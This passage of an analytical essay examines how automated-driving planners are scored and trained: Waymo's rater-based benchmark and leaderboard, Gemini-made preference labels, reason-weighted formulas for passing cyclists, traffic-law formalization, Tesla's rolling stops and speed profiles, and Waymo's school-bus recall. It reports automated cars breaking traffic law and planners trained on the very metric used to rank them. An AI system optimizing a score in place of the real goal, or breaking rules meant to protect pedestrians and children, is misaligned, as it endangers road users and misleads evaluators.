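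Suppose raters gave one trajectory 10 and another 8. A plan that deviates from the 10-point trajectory by 1.2 times the tolerance, and is far from the other, scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. A plan within the tolerance of the 8-point trajectory scores 8. The two plans would tie if the first deviated by about 1.1 times the tolerance. At 40 kilometres per hour, the lower-scoring plan may have missed the top score by 20 centimetres at the three-second mark, while the higher-scoring plan may follow a trajectory that broke traffic law.

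The regions can also hide differences that matter a great deal to people outside the car. A rater might give the best trajectory a 10, perhaps because it passes a pedestrian with 1.5 metres to spare at the three-second mark. A plan that leaves her half a metre is still inside the region and can earn the same 10.

Because the score has a floor of 4, plans of different quality can receive the same low score. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a plan turns right where all three rated trajectories turn left and earns a 4. A harmless manoeuvre that no rater scored would also earn a 4, as would a plan that matched a trajectory rated 0.

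Xu and colleagues checked the score by testing whether it rose as they improved a baseline model. It rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene. This is somewhat reassuring, but a more direct test would be to have new raters score the models' own plans and compare their scores with the formula's. Xu and colleagues also compared 19 submissions from other teams and found only a mild correlation between the rater score and closeness to the recorded drive, the usual measure until then. They take this as evidence that the new score is needed, but it shows only that the two measures differ, not which better reflects good driving.

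### Training on the score

A measure like this becomes an objective once a developer trains software to score higher on it. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model of three billion parameters trained this way. The model first learned to reproduce recorded driving from 83 hours in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the 479 scenes for which Waymo had released ratings. For each scene, the model generated eight trajectories, the formula scored them, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Apart from a small reward for writing the trajectory in the right format, the reward at this stage was based entirely on 1,437 human ratings, three per scene.

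On test scenes whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden, Poutine's score rose from 7.91 to 7.986, which won the challenge Waymo held that spring (Waymo, 2025). Xu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive. They conclude that the reward should match the measure used for evaluation. That is sound advice for winning a competition, but the higher score is not evidence of better driving, because Poutine was trained on the same formula used to score it.

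The floor also matters more in training than in a ranking. If all eight trajectories for a scene score the floor of 4, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one hits a pedestrian and another stops safely at a point no rater considered. This reward alone cannot teach a model that some failures are much worse than others.

Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. These are the highest published scores on the hidden test scenes, with Waymo's baseline for comparison. The figures for DriveMA and RAP, two systems from other teams, come from a list by Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*

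| System | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance (Seo and Joa) | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | 8.079 |
| NTR (two models combined) | 8.046 |
| RAP (two models combined) | 8.043 |
| SWIFT | 8.005 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.528 |

The leading systems use the ratings in different ways. Seo and Joa leave NVIDIA's driving model unchanged and train small networks on 120 of the rated scenes to adjust how strongly the model's written reasoning affects its trajectory. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their planner in *GGDriver* as pure imitation learning, but they also train a scorer to predict the rater score of each of 64 candidate plans, and the planner outputs the plan with the highest predicted score.

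Small gaps between scores in the table mean little. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, trained the same model twice with different random starting points, and the two versions scored 7.998 and 7.945. That difference of 0.053 is larger than the gap between any two neighbours in the table except Poutine and the baseline.

It is also unclear how a score above 8 relates to the quality of the driving. Rowe and colleagues report that the real drives in Waymo's recordings score only 8.13 on the 479 validation scenes with public ratings. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.27 for its own planner on those scenes. The planner may have scored higher because it planned better than the real cars drove, or because it learned what kind of trajectory tends to appear among the raters' candidates.

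Waymo ranks entries by an equally weighted average of their scores in the 11 categories, so a gain in construction zones offsets an equal drop in cyclist scenes. All ten systems that Sun and colleagues compare score lower in cyclist scenes than in pedestrian scenes. GGDriver, for example, scores 8.77 in construction zones, 8.10 with pedestrians and 7.85 with cyclists. A city that cared most about cyclists would give cyclist scenes more weight and might prefer another system.

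### A language model in the rater's place

Rating thousands of trajectories by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use models instead. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them from Waymo, start with a model that proposes 12 trajectories for a scene. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model, the camera images, a top-down picture of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. They prompt Gemini to consider the important objects, the likely movements and the risks before selecting one trajectory. Each scene yields 11 preference labels, because the selected trajectory is treated as preferred to each of the others.

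The driving model then learns from the labels by direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward. For a preferred trajectory a and a rejected one b, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β log(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)) − β log(π(b) ÷ π₀(b)))

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a trajectory, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Motional's researchers used to turn comparisons into scores. The loss falls as the model makes trajectory a more likely and trajectory b less likely, relative to the frozen copy.

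| Training | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.293 |
| Gemini's labels only | 7.443 |
| Copying the raters' favourite trajectory | 7.844 |
| Copying, then labels from human raters | 8.014 |
| Copying, then Gemini's labels | 8.164 |

These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard, because the model had extra data from inside Waymo. Within the table, Gemini's labels produced higher scores than the human ones, but this does not show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. *VL-DPO* gives as part of the explanation that Gemini supplied 11 comparisons per scene and the human ratings only three. Human labels did better on average distance from the raters' favourite trajectory, at 2.67 metres against 2.88. Gemini's own selections scored only 1% higher than the trajectories to which the original model gave the highest probability, and most of the improvement came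 from copying what people had preferred.

Gemini, rather than a human rater, chose the preferred trajectories in these labels. Its choices depend on the text and images it learned from, the decisions Google made in training it, and the instructions the researchers wrote. Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo. The researchers still test the resulting model against human raters' scores, but the raters scored only three trajectories per scene, and Gemini's choices influence how the model treats the others.

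One example in *VL-DPO* closely resembles the case at the kerb. A pedestrian crossing where she should not has almost reached the other side. The earlier versions of the model hold back, while the version trained on Gemini's labels moves on sooner. *VL-DPO* describes this plan as more efficient and more human-like. It may well be, but the passenger gains the time and the pedestrian has a car setting off behind her, so a machine-made label also settles a conflict of interest between them.

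*DriveJudge* (2026) proposes a way to test automated judges before anyone trains on their scores. People label 1,083 examples of driving as reasonable or unreasonable, and a good judge must score the reasonable ones higher. A separate measure records how well the judge detects unreasonable driving, because an average can hide missed cases when such driving is rare. The test would catch a judge that misses dangerous driving, but it cannot correct a bias that the labelers share.

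### What Waymo's own cars use

The Rater Feedback Score is a research benchmark, and no public evidence shows that Waymo trains its driverless taxis to maximise it. Waymo has described the rewards and the Critic it uses to train those taxis, but has not connected either to this rubric. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, outlines a driving model that takes in lidar and radar as well as camera images, whereas the open dataset provides only camera images. The closest public evidence of a link is *VL-DPO*, which uses the score to evaluate a model trained on Waymo's internal data. This shows that the company's researchers find the score useful, but it does not show that Waymo builds its taxis around it.

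The benchmark also only compares five seconds of planned movement with the rated trajectories, so no car follows the plan or has to recover from a mistake. Xu and colleagues accept this limit because realistic simulation of camera images requires too many resources. Li and colleagues ran their planner in a real vehicle, but they say those drives were not a statistical evaluation of safety. Leaderboard rank therefore does not indicate crash rates, which Waymo measures separately on the road.

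The rubric matters outside Waymo because other developers train on ratings made with it. A team in another country that uses the ratings also adopts Waymo's view that two minor faults equal one breach of the law, whether or not that country's traffic authority would agree.

### Trained raters or the public

Waymo's trained raters have advantages over the Mechanical Turk annotators in Motional's survey. They can study the scene from several camera angles, and they have to consider the law, including the rules for emergency vehicles, which an untrained viewer may not know. They also work from the same list of faults, which should make their scores more consistent, though Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters agree, how many raters there were or where they live. Waymo's dataset gives only one number per trajectory, whereas Motional published how its annotators split on each pair,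 which lets a reader find the cases where drivers disagree.

If every rater takes off 2 points for a breach of law, that shows they followed their instructions, but they may not think 2 is the right amount.

Accountability is harder to provide. Raters answer to the company, and a cyclist who thinks a 2-point deduction is too small for a near miss has nobody to appeal to. Asking the public instead would not necessarily solve this, since people who respond to the Moral Machine aren't accountable for their choices either. It might be better to divide the work as criminal law does, where a legislature sets the range of penalties and trained judges apply it. A public body could set the deductions after hearing from pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and trained raters could then look for the faults.

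The choice of deductions affects the scores. Under Waymo's rates, a near miss at the kerb scores 8, the same as a needless stop with some hesitation. If the public body doubled the deduction for safety to 4, the near miss would drop to 6 and the needless stop would remain at 8. Researchers outside Waymo cannot recalculate the existing scores this way because the released labels contain only totals. An 8 may mean that the car broke the law or that it was too timid.

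## Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

Waymo's rubric deducts 2 points for a breach of traffic law, so enough other faults can outweigh it. This matters when a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid centre lines. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants the car to keep its distance, and the policymaker responsible for the lines wants everyone to stay in lane. If the lane is too narrow for a safe pass, the car cannot satisfy all three.

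### What 18 experts said

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (July 2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues reported putting this scene to 18 experts on automated vehicles. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics and traffic psychology, but only one specialised in law. The researchers recruited the experts through professional networks and referrals, and did not select anyone for being a cyclist.

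The experts watched a video and read a description of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The passenger will reach the office on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing in either direction and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. Each minute behind the cyclist would make the passenger half a minute late.

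The experts were asked what would happen next. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Many of those who expected it to pass thought a human driver would take over, which is impossible in a car without a human driver. Some experts also said what the car should do, and most of them wanted it to cross the lines. They argued that a car close behind makes a cyclist uneasy, that a slow car frustrates other drivers and disrupts traffic, and that smoother traffic lowers emissions. Only the legal specialist said explicitly that the car should stay behind.

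The experts also ranked the three parties. In the journal version of the study, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) derive an order of priority from the interviews. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. Regulation and the safety of the wider traffic system come next, but the car may depart from a rule when following it would undermine something more important. Secondary values, such as the passenger's time and comfort, count only when safety does not suffer. The ranking question made an order like this easy to reach, because it described the cyclist and the policymaker as wanting safety and the passenger as wanting to get to work on time.

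### What reasons add to votes

Neither the Moral Machine nor Motional's survey asked people why they chose as they did. Suppose two people want the car to stay behind the cyclist, one because the law forbids crossing the line and the other because an oncoming car might appear. A vote counts their answers as the same, but a designer who knows their reasons can predict what they would want in a new situation. A change in the law might persuade the first person to let the car pass, and a clear view of the road might persuade the second. One British expert expected the car to pass because he or she thought British law allowed it.

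The same reason can also support opposite actions. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another cited it as a reason to pass and avoid disrupting traffic. A vote would record this as a conflict of preferences, but their reasons show that both want safety and disagree about how to achieve it. Evidence about crashes could help settle that disagreement.

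Suryana and colleagues base their work on meaningful human control, a theory that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. Its "tracking condition" requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. In this work, experts supplied the reasons on the cyclist's behalf, although the theory seems to call for asking cyclists themselves.

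### How the framework scores a trajectory

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) turned a similar scene into a formula in a companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They based it on footage of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. In their simulation, each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the speed limit is 30 km/h, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and there is no oncoming traffic.

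Each party has one reason, and a formula scores from 0 to 1 how well the car serves it at each moment:

policymaker = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

driver = e^(−0.2 × seconds of close following beyond 10)

cyclist = e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) × e^(−0.2 × seconds of close following beyond 5)

The "driver" corresponds to the passenger in the interviews. A party's score stays at 1 until the car crosses the line or passes the relevant limit. The limits come from another paper by the same team, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which took them from research on cyclists and drivers. The driver's limit for close following is 12 metres from the cyclist, and the cyclist's is 8 metres.

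The framework averages each party's score F over the trajectory and combines the averages:

total = B × (w_P × F_P + w_D × F_D + w_C × F_C)

The weights for the policymaker, driver and cyclist add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is 0.

Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap, using weights of one third each. Overtaking at a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. They say that overtaking at a small gap shows limited concern for the cyclist, whose safety the experts had put first.

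To illustrate this result, suppose the car has followed 6 metres behind the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the framework scores the next 20 seconds. Passing takes five seconds, during which the car keeps a constant distance from the cyclist and from the line. Everyone's score then returns to 1. These timings and distances are invented, but the formulas and limits are the published ones.

| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total at equal weights |
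|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass (1 m from cyclist, 1 m over line) | 0.955 | 0.856 | 0.760 | **0.857** |
| Wide pass (2 m from cyclist, 2 m over line) | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.762 | 0.845 |
| Stay behind | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.041 | 0.402 |

The extra metre of room adds only 0.002 to the cyclist's score, because 1 metre and 2 metres are both far short of 8 metres. It takes 0.037 off the policymaker's score. The car therefore passes close to the cyclist to avoid going further over the line. It would choose the wide pass only if the cyclist's weight were more than about 17 times the policymaker's.

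The car would stay behind the cyclist only if the policymaker had about 94% of the weight and the other parties split the rest equally. Even when the car is 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width, the policymaker's score at that moment is still 0.5, while the driver's score falls below 0.01 after 35 seconds of close following. Equal weights therefore give the parties very unequal influence, and the Munich planner's formula has the same problem.

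In a sensitivity analysis, Suryana and colleagues varied the weights given to the driver, cyclist and policymaker across their whole range. The preferred option was the small-gap pass when the driver had high priority, the large-gap pass when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. Small changes in weight could switch the choice abruptly.

The balance factor, B, does not prevent any of this, because it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount. It cannot change their ranking unless it is zero, in which case they all tie. B is the product of two numbers, one that falls as the weights move away from equality and one that is three times the smallest weight. It therefore penalises a designer who neglects the cyclist in setting the weights, but does not discourage a close pass. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the printed formula gives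 about 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification, but they do not propose better ones. Better weights may not be enough. In his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes from the interviews that people's reasons depend on context and do not work as fixed values or isolated cost terms. A formula with one fixed reason per party leaves out much of what the interviews found.

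### One voice among three, or a constraint

If the policymaker gets a third of the weight, the motorist and the cyclist can together override the law. The policymaker is also the only party in the formula who represents absent people, such as a driver about to come over the hill. Lawmakers have presumably already considered motorists' delay and cyclists' safety, so weighing the law against those interests counts them twice. These are good reasons to make the law a hard constraint and use the weights only to choose among lawful trajectories.

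The main objection to a strict constraint is that a policymaker who orders a solid line cannot know what the road will look like when a car reaches it. The interview question gave the policymaker's reason as everyone's safety, but the formula measures only the car's position in the lane. If the road is visibly clear, a car might cross the line and still keep everyone safe. The constraint could also keep the car behind a cyclist for miles.

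Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by writing an exception that lets a car cross the line to pass a slow cyclist when the road is clear. In the worked example, both passes would then be lawful, and the policymaker's score would no longer count against the wider one. The wider pass suits the driver equally well and the cyclist slightly better, so the car would choose it whenever the cyclist's preferences have any weight. The car would then give her a metre more room than it did when the law was weighed as one of three sets of preferences, rather than treated as a constraint.

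The supervision framework in Suryana and colleagues' other paper lies between these approaches. The planner normally penalizes prohibited areas so heavily that the car avoids them. When any party's score drops below 0.7, the planner looks for a new trajectory and can temporarily reduce that penalty. In the simulation, the car obeyed the law only until the driver lost patience and the driver's score fell below 0.7, at 11.5 seconds. It then crossed the line and reached its goal in 18 seconds, compared with 35 for a car that stayed behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues concede that a threshold cannot capture how people judge oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly terrain, yet poor visibility is a common reason for having a solid line.

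### What British and German law allow

Britain already has an exception of this kind. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line, if necessary and the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) or less. In the interview scene the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, so the exception would apply only if the car had been travelling at 20 miles per hour or less. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 kilometres per hour, well below the rule's limit.

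Germany's road traffic regulations forbid drivers from crossing a solid centre line, even partly, and make no similar exception for slow cyclists. They also require motorists to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. On a country road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car 1.8 metres wide needs 3.8 metres for itself and the gap, before counting any space for the cyclist, so it has to stay behind her. Section 1e requires an automated car to obey traffic law, so a developer in Germany could not lawfully program the pass that won in the simulation.

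### Turning a traffic rule into logic

A planner can respect such rules only if engineers first write them in a form that software can check. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) divides the work into three steps: analysing the rule's logic, writing it as a formula, and choosing thresholds. Many researchers use linear temporal logic for the formula. It adds terms for time, such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The part of the British rule that concerns cyclists might look like this:

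always [(solid line and not exception) → car does not cross]

exception = cyclist ahead and her speed ≤ 16 km/h and crossing necessary and road clear

The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be true". The exception goes in the first part, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends, so the ban does not apply when the exception does. Another method gives the exception a higher priority than the rule, much as in Motional's rulebook. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that handled Queensland's overtaking rules this way.

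Even with the formula written, somebody must decide what "clear" means. If passing takes five seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 42 metres. An unseen car approaching at the same speed covers the same distance, so the road must be empty for at least 83 metres, plus a margin. If the unseen car is doing 50, the figure rises to 111 metres. An engineer who chooses the lower figure assumes that oncoming drivers obey the speed limit, and the cyclist and the oncoming driver bear the risk if that assumption is wrong.

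Overtaking rules elsewhere raise similar problems. China's rule requires drivers to return to their lane once there is a "necessary safe distance" between the vehicles. The Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, restricts overtaking on the right but allows it in congested traffic. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) translates that rule into temporal logic and finds that defining congestion would require the vehicles' speeds, which its model leaves out. It suggests treating traffic as congested when all the other vehicles are moving below some threshold speed.

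German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) replaces this with a three-second gap, which is recommended practice in the United States and comes to about 42 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers who choose such a number take on part of a lawmaker's job by deciding how large a gap is enough.

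### Whether a car may break a rule

Supporters of flexibility point out that rule-makers cannot foresee every situation. Suryana and colleagues cite an example from the European Commission's expert group, in which a driver mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. A car that refused to do this might delay an ambulance to obey a rule meant to protect people. Several experts thought that staying behind the cyclist could also create danger by disrupting traffic. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should obey the law by default but may make limited exceptions for more important values, provided that it fully maintains safety.

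Supporters also note that people bend rules constantly, so a strictly obedient car may disturb the traffic around it. Bogdoll and colleagues used Waymo's recordings from six American cities to measure how much drivers bend them. Each vehicle scored 1 for full compliance and less the further it deviated. For instance, a car that keeps only half the three-second gap scores 0.5.

| Rule | Average score | Strict compliance |
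|---|---|---|
| Three-second gap | 0.867 | just over 50% |
| Speed limit | 0.967 | just over 60% |

A strictly compliant car would therefore leave more room than nearly half of these drivers, and some of them would probably pull into the space. It would also drive more slowly than many of the others, though few exceeded the limit by more than a third. These figures overstate lawbreaking because the three-second gap is only a recommendation and the speed analysis left out vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit. They also do not measure how often drivers cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. Most importantly, common driving habits are not necessarily safe. One expert who wanted the car to cross the line also said that cars should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers ignore them.

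The strongest argument for strict obedience depends on scale. A driver who crosses a line makes one decision and answers for it, but a company that programs the same decision repeats it in every car it operates. Suppose the software wrongly judges the road clear once in 100,000 passes. A careful human driver with that error rate might never make the mistake, while a fleet that passes 100,000 cyclists a week would make it about once a week. Oncoming drivers also rely on the line to keep traffic out of their lane, and they have not agreed to the company's exception. The company has a commercial interest in making the exception because it saves customers time. A similar issue arose when an American regulator objected to a Tesla feature that let cars roll through stop signs.

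The argument for flexibility is much stronger for the ambulance than for the cyclist. An emergency may leave no lawful way to protect someone, whereas the car behind the cyclist can wait. Slow cyclists are also common enough for lawmakers to decide in advance when a driver may pass them, as Britain's have done. A developer who thinks the British limit of 10 miles per hour is too low can ask the government to raise it, and cyclists can then argue against the change before any car acts on it. They couldn't do that if the developer made the exception by lowering a weight.

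## Driving styles set by manufacturers and customers

Tesla once let owners switch on its own exception to the rule that cars must stop at stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describes this "rolling stop" feature. From October 2020, it let a car pass through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, the car had a clear enough view, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped.

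A driver who rolls through an empty junction probably applies much the same test. But the exception protected a pedestrian only if the car detected her, and a full stop would have given it more time to do so. Tesla knew of no crash or injury linked to the feature. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla described the recall as voluntary and said it was acting because entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

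Some owners whose cars made rolling stops may not have specifically wanted them. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* describes a later version of the software with three driving styles, Chill, Average and Assertive. Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, so an owner who chose Average because Chill changed lanes too rarely would have got rolling stops as well.

A year later, regulators pressed Tesla into a much larger recall because the software could behave unsafely at junctions and did not always follow speed limits, according to Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023). The regulators' examples again included cars that failed to stop completely.

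### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla now calls the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in most countries. Under the definition used here it is not an automated driving system, because a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The driver chooses one of five speed profiles, which Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, defines as follows:

| Profile | What Tesla says the car does |
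|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

Sloth stays below the speed limit, but the definitions set no maximum for how far above it the faster profiles, including Mad Max, may go. Drivers could once use the scroll wheel to set how far above the limit the car might go. According to Tesla's release notes, as reproduced by the third-party site Tessie in *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the wheel now changes the profile instead, and a more assertive profile brings a higher maximum speed.

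Many owners dislike the change. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that some find Standard too fast while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit, and that the profiles behave differently after each update. Owners also want to choose their speed separately from their driving style. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company would not restore the old maximum speed setting, which he called an "anti pattern" (a design to avoid). He also repeated that Tesla wants the software to suit each driver's preferences. Tesla therefore seems to prefer to infer what drivers want rather than let them set a maximum speed.

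This leaves drivers responsible for a speed they did not exactly choose. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped for going 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone. He blamed the software, but the police told him he was still legally responsible. A writer for the website Electrek got a ticket after his car reached 78 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone, although he had chosen the Standard profile. There is a case for holding drivers responsible, since they can brake or pick a slower profile, but Tesla removed the control that let them set a maximum speed in advance.

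The American regulator NHTSA took the same view of responsibility when it asked Tesla for information about Mad Max in October 2025. It said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That month the agency had also opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern the software as a whole, so they do not show that Mad Max, the fastest profile, is more dangerous than the others. In March 2026 the agency gave Tesla until 13 April to answer some of its questions (NHTSA, 2026).

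Tesla doesn't offer the same driving profiles everywhere. In June 2026 The Driven, an Australian website, tested a version with four profiles, the most assertive of which was Hurry.

European regulators have gone further by limiting what the driver may choose. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system after more than a year and a half of testing, but stressed that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". The approved version had a speed margin that let the car exceed the limit by up to 50%. It could also use what Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, calls a contextual speed setting, which follows the surrounding traffic when the car is unsure of the limit. If most of that traffic is speeding, the car's speed then depends on other drivers' habits rather than the legal limit.

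In September 2026 a Belgian road safety group published the results of its tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels. The system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it and attempted to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz (2026), *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). Six days later the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, asked the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. It argued that the speed offset breaches European and United Nations rules (ETSC (2026)).

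The Dutch regulator has since approved an update that cuts the allowed margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10% and resets it to zero whenever the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. In a 30 zone, the highest speed falls from 45 kilometres per hour to 33. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 45 has 2.25 times the energy of one at 30, and a car at 33 has 1.21 times. Nine other EU countries recognise the Dutch approval, and an EU-wide vote on approving the system could come in December 2026 at the earliest. The update also renames the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which describes the driver's role more accurately.

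### Waymo's move towards assertive driving

The company chooses the driving style of a driverless taxi, and Waymo has changed its choice. Its cars had a reputation for extreme politeness, but by late 2025 it was trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

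Ludwick also argued that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry now crosses the line to pass it, as a human driver would. Most of the experts wanted the same exception for passing the slow cyclist, but here the obstacle is an empty vehicle that may not move for some time.

Other examples are harder to defend as conflicts between rules. Bindley saw a Waymo leave a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it, without waiting its turn, and then change lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. At the time, California police could not ticket a driverless car, so the officers got an apology from a Waymo employee over the car's speaker. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through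 a stop sign, but the company says it designs its cars to stop fully.

People's opinions of the new style depended partly on whether they were riding in the car, driving near it or walking. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck behind parked cars. She now rides them there happily, though some passes have seemed very close from the back seat. Sophia Yen, who was driving behind two Waymos as they changed lanes in a tunnel, compared them to aggressive New York taxis. Another driver, Cossette Drossler, did not want to wait behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but did not entirely trust it to judge when rolling through was safe. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its bonnet on a crossing. He preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.

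Four people in a newspaper article are too few to generalize from, and the reporter may have chosen them because they disagree. But Schreiber's experience was not isolated. Six months earlier, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had described Waymos starting to roll before a pedestrian had quite cleared the crossing, which most human drivers do although it is technically illegal. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had been tracking such changes and took a reporter along to observe them. In the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, a car that starts sooner behaves as if it had a lower w. The passenger saves a second or two, but the car is moving behind the pedestrian while she is still on the crossing.

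Waymo can reply that its cars remain much safer than human drivers, with a reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 100 million driverless miles. That is a strong record, but it combines years of polite driving with years of assertive driving, so it cannot show how the new style affected risk. It also does not count experiences like Schreiber's, because nothing hit him.

### School buses and the order of two priorities

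American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until children have finished getting on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

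Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to make its cars considerate by keeping them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this as the cause and does not mention assertive driving. The remedy reversed two priorities, so that staying put for children now comes before getting out of the bus's way. Both rules are reasonable, and either would look harmless on a developer's public list. The danger came from their order in one situation, which an outsider could hardly have noticed without seeing the cars drive.

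Waymo updated its cars in November and filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The company claimed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Nobody yet knew whether the repair worked, and the two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk in the meantime. By continuing the service, Waymo avoided losing fares and inconveniencing its passengers but left any remaining risk with schoolchildren.

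The violations continued after the repair. By January 2026, Austin's school district had counted 24, some after the recall (Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 12 January, a Waymo there stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, records that five other vehicles illegally passed the bus during the same stop. That doesn't excuse the mistake, but it lends some support to Waymo's low opinion of human drivers around school buses.

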